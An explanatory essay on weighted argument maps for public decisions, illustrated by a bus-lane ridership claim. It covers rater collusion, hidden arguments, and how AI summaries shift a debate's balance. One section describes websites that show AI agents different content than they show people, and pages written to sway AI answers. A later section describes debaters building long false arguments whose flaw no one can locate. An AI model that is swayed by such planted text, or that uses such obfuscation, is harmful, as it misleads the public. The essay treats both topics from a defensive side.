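*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied the opposite attack, in which raters bury good notes. In its simulations, a coordinated group making up about 20% of raters could suppress every helpful note from one side and leave the other side's notes almost untouched. Suppressing nine in ten of the targeted notes took between 5% and 19% of raters, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and which notes they rated. X's data covers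 about 1.15 million raters, so even 5% would mean some 58,000 accounts. If the same share applied to a city's consultation site with 300 raters, it would mean fifteen people.

### Documents written for AI readers

Someone who can't vote on a map may still be able to influence its verdict by publishing a document that the model will read. Publishing it in several places is more effective, since the small models that Metales and colleagues tested accepted reprinted claims far more often.

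A website can also show an AI system different content than it shows people. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) reports content differences on 3.2% to 4.6% of sites when the visitor identified itself as an AI system, compared with 2.9% for an unknown bot. The excess is small, and not all of it is an attempt to persuade. The clearest case was a publisher that showed sponsored content to AI answer engines and hid it from people and from the main search engine's crawler. Anyone who checked that source in a browser would not have seen the text the model received. A map-maker can guard against this by saving that text and comparing it with the page an ordinary visitor gets.

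Other pages look the same to everyone, but their authors have rewritten them to influence AI answers. *GEO-Flag* (2026) describes a test for detectors of such pages, with 2,000 optimised texts and 1,200 ordinary ones. Two thirds of the ordinary texts are also AI-written or AI-polished, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising a language model's style. Even a perfect detector would show only that an author wanted to be quoted, so an optimised page about bus lanes may still be correct.

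### Honest people from one side

A map can be lopsided without any fake accounts. Suppose the city advertises its consultation mainly to drivers. Three of them add sincere, distinct reasons to doubt the ridership claim: other drivers will block the lane, the stops are badly placed, and fares are about to rise. Each reason gets 0.4. The verdict falls to 0.47 under DF-QuAD, 0.37 under quadratic energy and 0.24 under log-odds, so all three rules now reject the claim. If three bus riders had also offered equally strong reasons for the claim, all three rules would still have accepted it.

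The number of arguments on each side partly depends on who heard about the consultation and had time to take part. Checks for duplicates or fake accounts would not catch this, because it involves neither.

Honest raters cause similar trouble in the simulations by Truong and colleagues. Without any manipulation, the algorithm often failed to publish more than 40% of the helpful notes. It missed more helpful notes and published more unhelpful ones when people mostly rated notes from their own side. When the notes were highly polarised, nearly 80% of those it published were unhelpful. The simulated raters follow the algorithm's assumptions about how people rate. Real raters could cause more errors because their views don't fit on one scale.

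### When it pays to hide an argument

Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead to good outcomes even when everyone pursues their own interests. Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, applied it to maps without weights. Their rule accepts arguments step by step, starting with those that nothing attacks, much as Han and colleagues' method does for documents. They found that people don't always do best by revealing everything they know.

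The bus-lane debate could produce such a case. A supporter of the lane wants the argument about the other city to stand. An opponent objects that free fares explain the rise there. A third person replies that the free fares started only after the passenger count. The supporter has records showing that the free fares came first. Publishing them would defeat the reply, restore the objection and defeat the supporter's own argument, so the supporter has a reason to withhold them. The supporter has the same incentive on a weighted map. If the objection has a strength of 0.9, the reply 0.8 and the records 0.9, DF-QuAD gives 0.52 with the records and 0.57 without them.

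The chain comes from an example by Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, in which each person cares about a single argument. They prove that hiding arguments never helps a person if none of their own arguments attacks their favourite, either directly or through a chain of attacks. The 2008 paper gives a similar condition for people who want as many of their arguments accepted as possible. An example in the later paper shows that this condition is not necessary, contrary to the 2008 paper's claim. In that example, one of a person's arguments threatens another through a chain of attacks, but a third argument from the same person always blocks the threat, so hiding gains nothing.

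If people can also invent arguments, Rahwan and colleagues need the further condition that no argument a person lacks could help defend their favourite. A public debate can hardly ever meet this condition, because a person can nearly always make up an answer to an objection, and a language model can write it in seconds. Someone therefore has to check whether the evidence exists.

Speaking order can also change the verdict. Rahwan and Larson (2009), in *Argumentation and Game Theory*, describe Alice, who wants to go to the ballet, and Brian, who wants to go to a football match. Each would rather join the other than stay at home, and each has an unanswerable objection to the other's plan. If Alice speaks first, she says she is too ill to be outdoors. Brian's objection to the ballet would then keep them both at home, so he doesn't raise it, and they go to the ballet. If Brian speaks first, they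 go to the match. Asking everyone to submit their arguments before seeing anyone else's removes the advantage of speaking first.

*Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (2013) proves that choosing the best arguments to reveal belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is efficient in every case. This difficulty gives little protection against manipulation on a small map, since someone with ten arguments has only 1,024 selections to try.

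Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, rely on the correct side often having more evidence to choose from. In their example, a politician asks two economists for four historical cases each about minimum wages. One economist has 32 supporting cases and the other has 8, so both can easily supply four, and the politician learns nothing. The politician could instead publish a random ranking of every possible set of four cases beforehand, and the economist who submits the higher-ranked set would win. The first economist can choose from 35,960 sets and the second from only 70, so the economist who is wrong would win about once in 500 debates.

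A city could do something similar by picking cities at random and asking each side for evidence from them. This works only if someone verifies every case and the better-supported side is right. It also doesn't account for how strong each case is.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Checking every step becomes impractical when an argument is very long. In experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a false answer in which neither side could locate the mistake. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but could only say that each step had a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can make the same objection to an honest long argument, so the judge can't tell the honest argument from the dishonest one.

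A simplified example involves a huge number that is known not to be prime. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but anyone who could reliably tell which could also find the number's factors.

Spot checks don't help much. If one step in a hundred is wrong, checking ten at random finds it only 10% of the time. A map that listed the steps as a hundred separate pros would make matters worse, because DF-QuAD would give them a combined strength of almost exactly 1, even though a single false step is enough to ruin the argument.

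Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a method in which one AI system breaks its claim into smaller claims and a second, the estimator, gives each a probability. The first must then name a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If it can't, the estimator wins. They prove that, on average, an honest estimator can defeat a false argument this way without much more computation than its opponent uses. However, the method also rejects correct arguments whose conclusion changes when the probabilities of the steps change slightly. That seems acceptable for a public map, because the weights on its arguments are seldom accurate enough to support such a conclusion anyway. These are mathematical results, and they don't show how well people or current models would play either role.

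### How much each argument moves the verdict

An auditor with limited time should start with the arguments that affect the verdict most. One way to find them is to delete each argument on its own and recalculate the verdict. Another is to add the arguments one at a time in every possible order and average the change each one makes, which gives its Shapley value. The two measures give these results for the bus-lane map under DF-QuAD.

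| Argument | Effect of deleting it | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Similar lane elsewhere | −0.09 | +0.185 |
| Travel-time model | −0.06 | +0.145 |
| Rider survey | −0.04 | +0.11 |
| Years of falling ridership | +0.15 | −0.20 |
| Construction closures | +0.10 | −0.15 |

The Shapley values add up to +0.09, the total amount by which the arguments raised the verdict from 0.5. The effects of deletion, read as contributions, add up to −0.06, which would wrongly suggest that the arguments lowered the verdict. Shapley values are therefore better for dividing credit among the arguments, while deletion is better for showing what would happen if an argument turned out to be fake.

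*Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (Al Anaissy, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) studies both approaches on maps that contain only attacks. Its version of deletion first removes any attacks on the argument, so it measures the effect the argument would have if nobody had answered it. Once the free fares are on the map as an attack on the similar lane, simply deleting the similar lane would lower the verdict by only 0.01, but its impact if unanswered is 0.09. A high unanswered impact means that the verdict depends on the rebuttal, so the auditor needs to check the rebuttal.

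Testing arguments one at a time can miss a coordinated campaign. Suppose someone has added four copies of the argument about the similar lane, bringing the log-odds verdict to 0.999. Deleting any one of the five lowers the verdict by just 0.003, so each looks harmless. Deleting all four copies returns it to 0.80. In *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles*, Naudot, Brännström and colleagues (2026) define measures for whole groups of arguments, such as all those from one participant. They show that two arguments can each lower a score while together they raise it. This can happen when both rebut the same strong con but also count slightly against the claim. One rebuttal is enough to counter the con, so adding the second only lowers the score, but removing both would restore the con's effect.

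The best argument on a map should have a large impact, so a large impact isn't evidence of manipulation. Auditors can use the measures to choose which arguments to examine, but someone still has to read each one and check its source.

### What the defences cost

| Defence | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting repetition | Copies and paraphrases | May merge distinct arguments, and leaves false rebuttals alone |
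| Identity checks | Cheap fake accounts | Shut out some honest people |
| Requiring support from opposed groups | Votes from one side only | Hides many good contributions and delays others |
| Random samples of participants | Campaigns and uneven turnout | Recruiting people takes time and money |
| Measuring each argument's impact | Hidden dependence on one person or source | Someone has to investigate the results |

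Selvam and colleagues estimate that phone verification raises the price of a fake account on X to only about $3 a month. Stricter checks would cost attackers more but would also exclude more legitimate contributors. Adding tests to block automated voting, or raising the threshold for publishing notes, would delay corrections that need to appear quickly.

Requiring agreement across groups is slow. According to figures that Truong and colleagues cite, X published only 8.3% of submitted notes between January 2021 and January 2025, with an average delay of 26 hours. Such a delay matters less to a city that has months to decide about a bus lane than to a social network. The larger problem for the city is that agreement measures how widely a claim is accepted. A well-documented fact that drivers dislike, such as the rise in the other city, would get a low weight because only bus riders support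 it.

Random sampling is the most promising of these defences against organised voting. If only a random 1% of accounts could vote on a given note, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts, raising the cost from $30 to about $3,000. X has introduced a milder version in which everyone can still rate any note. X also calculates a separate score from the ratings it requested, and blocks the note if that score differs too much from its usual score.

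A city could draw its sample from the register of residents. If 500 members of a drivers' campaign vote on an open website where 1,000 people take part, they cast half the votes. A random sample of 100 from a city of 200,000 would probably include none of them. The sample also corrects for uneven turnout, provided that most of those invited agree to take part. But the sampled residents may not know about the free fares in the other city, so it makes sense to let anyone submit arguments and evidence, and let only the sample vote on questions of value or popularity.

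None of this restrains the operator, who chooses the sample, the rule and the wording of the claim. The best protection is to fix all three in public before any arguments arrive and to publish every later change. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) describes how to search a record of such changes for the smallest set that explains why one claim came to rank above another. Publishing everything also helps attackers, since X's open code and data let anyone estimate how its algorithm will score a note. But openness also lets outside researchers look for weaknesses, and an operator who keeps the rule and the weights secret could change the verdict without anyone noticing.

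## Turning the map into a summary for readers

Most residents will never open the bus-lane map but will read a short summary of it, perhaps this one: "Ridership will probably be at least 10% higher a year after the lane opens (59%). Ridership rose after a similar lane opened elsewhere, a travel-time model predicts more riders, and surveyed riders expect to travel more often. Long closures may drive some riders away."

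Every sentence in the summary comes from the map, but the summary leaves out the years of falling ridership. Anyone who rebuilt the map from the summary and applied DF-QuAD would get 0.74. The full map gives 59%, which looks too cautious when readers see three pros and only one con.

The summary also omits the assumptions behind the 59%, so a reader can't tell that the claim started at 0.5, that starting at 0.3 would have given 0.43, or that adding log-odds would have given 0.80. Some scores are very misleading without such details. In the system for labelling industrial records that Akhtar and Freeman describe, the formula always gives an argument with no supporters or attackers a strength between 0.50 and 0.73. Such an argument with a base score of 0 gets 0.50, which looks like an even chance. Akhtar and Freeman warn that their scores aren't calibrated, but someone copying the number into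 a report can easily leave that warning out.

Language models often drop qualifications when they summarize. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee analysed almost 5,000 AI summaries of scientific texts and found inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases, according to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*.

### Summaries of European Parliament debates

In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues measure how a summary changes the balance of a debate. They used European Parliament debates from 2006 to 2008, each about the numbered provisions of a proposal. Each provision was a root claim with a base score of 0.5, and each argument from a speech started at 0.2. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled pairs of sentences as support, attack or neither, and DF-QuAD computed a score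 for every provision. The researchers then built a second map in much the same way from an AI summary of the debate.

Their measure of balance-consistency is the share of provisions whose scores are on the same side of 0.5 in both maps. A provision at exactly 0.5 in the debate has to stay there to count. A second measure counts the provisions whose scores differ by no more than 0.1. These are the results for two debates, each summarized by Claude Sonnet and by the smaller Claude Haiku.

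| Measure | Debate 1, Sonnet | Debate 1, Haiku | Debate 2, Sonnet | Debate 2, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance-consistency | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Share of provisions within 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Average share of pros in the debate | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average share of pros in the summary | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

Provision 15 in the second debate called for the EU's Better Regulation programme to continue and for reports on its progress. It scored 0.47 in the debate, which means slight net opposition. It scored 0.89 in Haiku's summary, which had three supporting arguments and only one attack, a complaint that the report favoured large companies and could worsen inequality. It scored 0.54 in Sonnet's summary, which had five supporting arguments and six attacks.

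The errors were mostly upward. The paper lists scores for seven provisions from this debate. In the debate itself, two scored above 0.5, four scored 0.50 after rounding, and one, provision 15, scored below. Both summaries put all seven above 0.5.

### How much of the shift comes from the arithmetic

The debates contain between 107 and 198 arguments each and the summaries contain far fewer, so saturation in DF-QuAD would make their scores differ even if the summaries were perfectly fair. For example, a provision with 40 pros and 20 cons, all at 0.2, scores 0.51. If a summary keeps one in ten arguments from each side, the provision has four pros and two cons and scores 0.62. The summary fails the test of staying within 0.1 even though it keeps exactly the same ratio of pros to cons.

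The uniform base score determines the size and even the direction of this effect. If every argument started at 0.05, the same debate would score 0.61 and the same summary 0.54, so the summary would look understated. The researchers also tried 0.15 and 0.25, which changed little, but those values are too close to 0.2 to rule out saturation.

Saturation alone can't move a provision across 0.5, because when all arguments are equally strong, the side with more of them stays ahead. But it leaves many provisions so close to 0.5 that a trivial difference determines which side they fall on. With 40 pros and 41 cons, a provision scores 0.49999, which counts as net opposition. A summary with two arguments on each side would describe that debate reasonably well, but it would score exactly 0.5 and count as a failure. Sonnet's summary also fails on provision 15, because it moves the score from 0.47 to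 0.54.

The researchers built the two maps differently, which may explain more of the rise. In the debate map, an argument from a speech can support or attack only earlier ones, but in the summary map links can run both ways, so two sentences can support each other. Under DF-QuAD, two sentences that support each other and start at 0.2 rise to 0.36, then 0.49, and eventually almost to 1. Provision 15 has three supporters and one attacker. If all four stayed at 0.2, the provision would score 0.64. If the supporters raised one another to full strength, it would score 0.90. In Haiku's summary, four of the seven listed provisions scored exactly 0.90, and provision 15 scored 0.89.

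The labels are uncertain as well. Haiku matched the human labels on 68% of a test set. The human annotators agreed on 77%, and their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.30 to 0.54 depending on the topic. Some labels for provision 15 look doubtful. For example, one of the six attacks in Sonnet's summary is that politicians nearly always waste money, which is a weak argument against reporting on regulation.

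Haiku's summary still left out most of the criticism that Sonnet's kept, and readers can check that without any formula. The scores of 0.19 to 0.53 are much weaker evidence, because they reflect saturation, loops and wrong labels as well as lost arguments. A fairer test would score random sets of arguments from the debate, each the same size as the summary's set, under the same linking rules. If the summary's score fell well outside their range, its selection would be biased.

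### Whose arguments disappear

A larger study of the same parliament does not use DF-QuAD. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarize 50 debates. They then had another model reconstruct each speech from the summary alone, and measured how closely the result matched the original. For four of the five models, how well speakers were represented depended on when they spoke, and two small models left out many of those who spoke in the middle. Speakers of languages other than English were also represented less well, even when the models worked from official translations, and left-of-centre parties were represented better.

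The effect of speaking order was reduced when the models summarized each speech separately under fixed headings (issue, position, argument and proposal), combined the results under each heading, and only then wrote the summary. Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers didn't reduce it. Differences between languages and parties remained even with the separate summaries. For a map-maker, these results suggest writing the summary from the finished map, one argument at a time, instead of asking a model to summarize the transcript again.

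AI summaries also represent people with unusual opinions less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test in which 18 models summarized 1,000 opinions on US tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. Participants who thought most Americans disagreed with them scored lower for representation, by up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI on a scale from 0 to 1. Randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002. The gap is small but consistent across models. It also appeared for participants whose reasoning was unusual, who were almost entirely different people from the first group.

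Those scores came from a specially trained model whose ratings correlated only moderately with those of human judges (about 0.48). Ordinary chatbots did worse, with correlations below 0.4, so asking one whether a summary is fair is a weak check.

Wording the prompt in terms of frequencies may help. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) found that such prompts made opinion summaries fairer, particularly with larger models. Counts also help readers, since "12 of 40 speakers" is more precise than "some speakers".

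### Emphasis, tone and their effect on readers

A summary can include both sides and still favour one of them. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) asked eight models about 28 contested topics and compared the answers with a professional debater's lists of the main arguments on each side. Even when given 1,000 words, no model asserted more than 58.4% of the listed arguments on average, and shorter answers covered fewer. In one answer about capital punishment, the model raised the arguments for abolition only to dismiss them. All eight models leaned libertarian on social questions and left on economic ones, both in which arguments they included and in how much space they gave them.

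Some evidence also suggests a bias towards whichever side is labelled "pro". In *Clash of Languages* (2026), 11 models argued for or against various positions. When the scoring showed an imbalance, it favoured the pro side 11.5 times as often as the con side. The models also hedged more when arguing the con side. Most of the imbalance came from the same three topics, so the result may depend on those topics. A map-maker can test for this bias by negating the root claim and asking for a second summary.

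News summaries seem to err in the opposite direction, towards neutrality, though that may not be a problem. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, checked 41,331 summaries that three web browsers made of articles from 15 US outlets. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted only 2.5%. About 31% of the ideologically slanted articles got a more neutral summary, while only 2.6% of the neutral ones got a slanted one. The browsers toned down 56% of the angry articles. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, likewise found that nine models drifted towards centrist framing.

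Softening the language on one side of a debate can change how strong its argument seems, even though removing anger from a news report may help readers. Suppose "long construction closures will drive riders away" becomes "construction may cause some inconvenience", and readers rate the objection 0.2 instead of 0.4. The DF-QuAD verdict then rises from 0.59 to 0.64.

Readers do respond to such changes. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health topics. Some pages included an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. Attitudes moved towards the summary by about a quarter of a standard deviation in both cases, so the average person who saw a summary leaned further in its direction than roughly 60% of those who saw none. Support for related policies moved clearly only when the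 summary stressed harms. Placing the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle had a further effect on attitudes, but this was clear only for harm-focused summaries. The summaries were one-sided by design, and the study measured attitudes only immediately afterwards.

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of a review than after reading the review itself, because the summary was more positive. Summaries may not usually shift reviews in that direction. In related tests on four small, older models, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) found that when a summary changed the sentiment of a product review, the change was most often from positive to neutral (*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*).

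### Whether both sides deserve equal space

Giving each side the same number of words to avoid bias can mislead readers when the evidence is lopsided. If 19 out of 20 comparable bus lanes had raised ridership by at least 10%, equally long paragraphs on the successes and the failure would make the question seem open. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) calls this false balance, and distinguishes facts, which can be checked, from opinions, where no answer is objectively correct.

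The usual remedy in science journalism is to give each position space in proportion to its evidence, as *A dangerous balancing act* recommends. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* cites earlier studies in which newspaper articles written this way reduced the effect of misleading claims on readers' beliefs.

It isn't clear how often language models produce false balance. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a test that checked chatbots' answers to health questions for false balance, but the questions were designed to provoke bad answers, and the headline figure also includes other faults. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that none of three models shifted to false balance when users expressed scepticism about science, and that one asserted the scientific consensus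 more strongly.

If a summary gave each argument space according to its weight, errors in the weights would be harder to notice, because an underrated argument would also get less explanation. Space should depend partly on what readers need to know. The free fares in the other city deserve a full sentence even if only one resident mentioned them, since they may remove the strongest reason to expect more riders.

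Whether to build the lane is a question of value, so a reasonable default is to give the riders' and the shopkeepers' positions equal space and report how many people hold each. The benchmark that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan use, which treats every listed argument alike, also suits questions of value better than factual ones.

### Choosing what to publish

The publisher of a map can summarize it in ways other than a single number. With each alternative, the publisher makes a different claim, which can be wrong in its own way.

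| What readers get | Bus-lane example | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 59% | Claims with this score come true about 59% of the time |
| A range | 0.495 to 0.68 | The score stays in this range if no weight is off by more than 0.1 |
| The arguments without a score | Three pros and two cons | The list is complete and fairly worded |
| The points on which the verdict turns | "If free fares explain the rise elsewhere, the score falls from 0.59 to 0.50" | These facts would change the verdict most |
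| Reported non-agreement | "Riders and shopkeepers still disagree about parking" | These positions are real, and the discussion didn't reconcile them |

A publisher who summarizes the map as a single score makes the strongest claim, and can't support it without a forecasting record. A range is better, but readers may assume it contains the true probability. A plain list of arguments avoids false precision, but its order and wording still influence readers, who have to weigh the arguments themselves.

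For a factual claim, the most useful option is to name the points that could change the verdict. This gives readers something to investigate, and it is informative even to someone who distrusts the formula. The 0.50 in the example is also the same under all three combining rules. Finding these points takes more work, because someone has to test changes to the map and judge which are plausible.

In disputes about values, reporting the disagreement is more honest than averaging the positions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) calls for methods that represent diverse views without turning them into a false consensus. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to do this for policymakers. It creates AI characters with different backgrounds and values, has them debate proposals, and records their objections in an argument graph.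 If the characters don't agree, the system reports the disagreement as a finding, with the reasons behind each position. It can also assess the same proposals by several standards, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

A language model invented the characters whose positions appear in such a report. If the model doesn't include a shopkeeper among them, nobody in the debate will mention parking, and the characters may agree on a plan that half the street opposes. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say the output is neither a decision procedure nor a consultation of the population. A city can use the same format with less risk by filling it with what residents said.

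### Letting readers contest the score

A reader who disagrees with a verdict may want to change it. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives each link a weight between 0 and 1 and lets the user choose a target score for the root claim. An algorithm calculates how sensitive the score is to each weight, adjusts all the weights slightly to bring the score closer to the target, and repeats until it gets there. The paper proves that every score between the lowest and the highest possible can be reached with some set of weights, and the algorithm always found a solution on randomly generated maps.

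On the bus-lane map, changing the link weights can move DF-QuAD's verdict anywhere from 0.15 (ignoring the pros) to 0.94 (ignoring the cons) without new facts. Someone who wants 0.50 can get it by lowering the weights on the three pros' links from 1 to about 0.66. That makes sense for one of the paper's examples, a film recommendation, because the link weights are supposed to reflect the user's taste. For a claim about ridership, it amounts to choosing a conclusion and then finding weights to fit it.

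Anyone contesting a factual claim should therefore start by giving a reason. The resident who knows about the free fares submits that fact, someone checks it, and the map-maker recalculates the verdict and publishes the change. The algorithm can still show sceptical readers what they would have to believe to reject the claim. If they would have to cut every pro by a third, they can ask whether they have grounds for that. For the value question, the city could let residents set their own link weights and publish how the resulting verdicts vary.

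### Helping people discuss without giving them a verdict

An AI system can also help a debate without offering a conclusion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues reported in October 2026 on a randomized trial with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. Beforehand, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their view, their knowledge and assumptions, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and a third set watched an unrelated video.

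Discussions held after people used the chatbot scored higher on a quality index based on justifying one's position, respecting others and looking for common ground. They scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than discussions after the video and 0.27 higher than those after unassisted writing. In groups whose members disagreed at the start, the advantage over the video was 0.38 standard deviations, and there was no clear benefit in the other groups. Writing without AI didn't detectably improve discussions.

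The chatbot didn't appear to steer people towards a conclusion. By the end, opinions had moved by about the same amount in all three conditions, 0.73 to 0.79 points on a seven-point scale, though more of the movement came before the discussion for those who had used the chatbot. The main weakness is that the language model behind the chatbot also scored the discussions, so the scores may be biased towards a style the chatbot had encouraged. The researchers checked these scores against another model's and against human judgments of 108 messages. They didn't measure whether participants' beliefs became more accurate, and nobody used an argument map.

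A city could try the same approach by asking residents what they know about ridership and what a shopkeeper might say before showing them any verdict on the bus lane. This takes a few minutes and doesn't depend on the weights being right.

### A checklist for publishers

1. State what the score means. If it is a probability, give the method's record on past claims, or state that it has none.

2. Print the combining rule, the root claim's base score and the range beside the verdict.

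3. Write the summary from the map, argument by argument. Link each sentence to its source, and list the arguments you left out.

4. Rebuild a small map from the summary and recalculate the verdict. If the original map is large, compare the result with random selections of the same size.

5. Ask people from each side, including those with the least common views, whether the summary states their position fairly.

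6. On factual questions, give space according to the evidence and to what could change the verdict. On questions of value, give each main position its best case and count the people who hold it.

7. Put the arguments and the points on which the verdict turns before the score.

8. Tell readers how to submit a missing fact, and publish every change that results.
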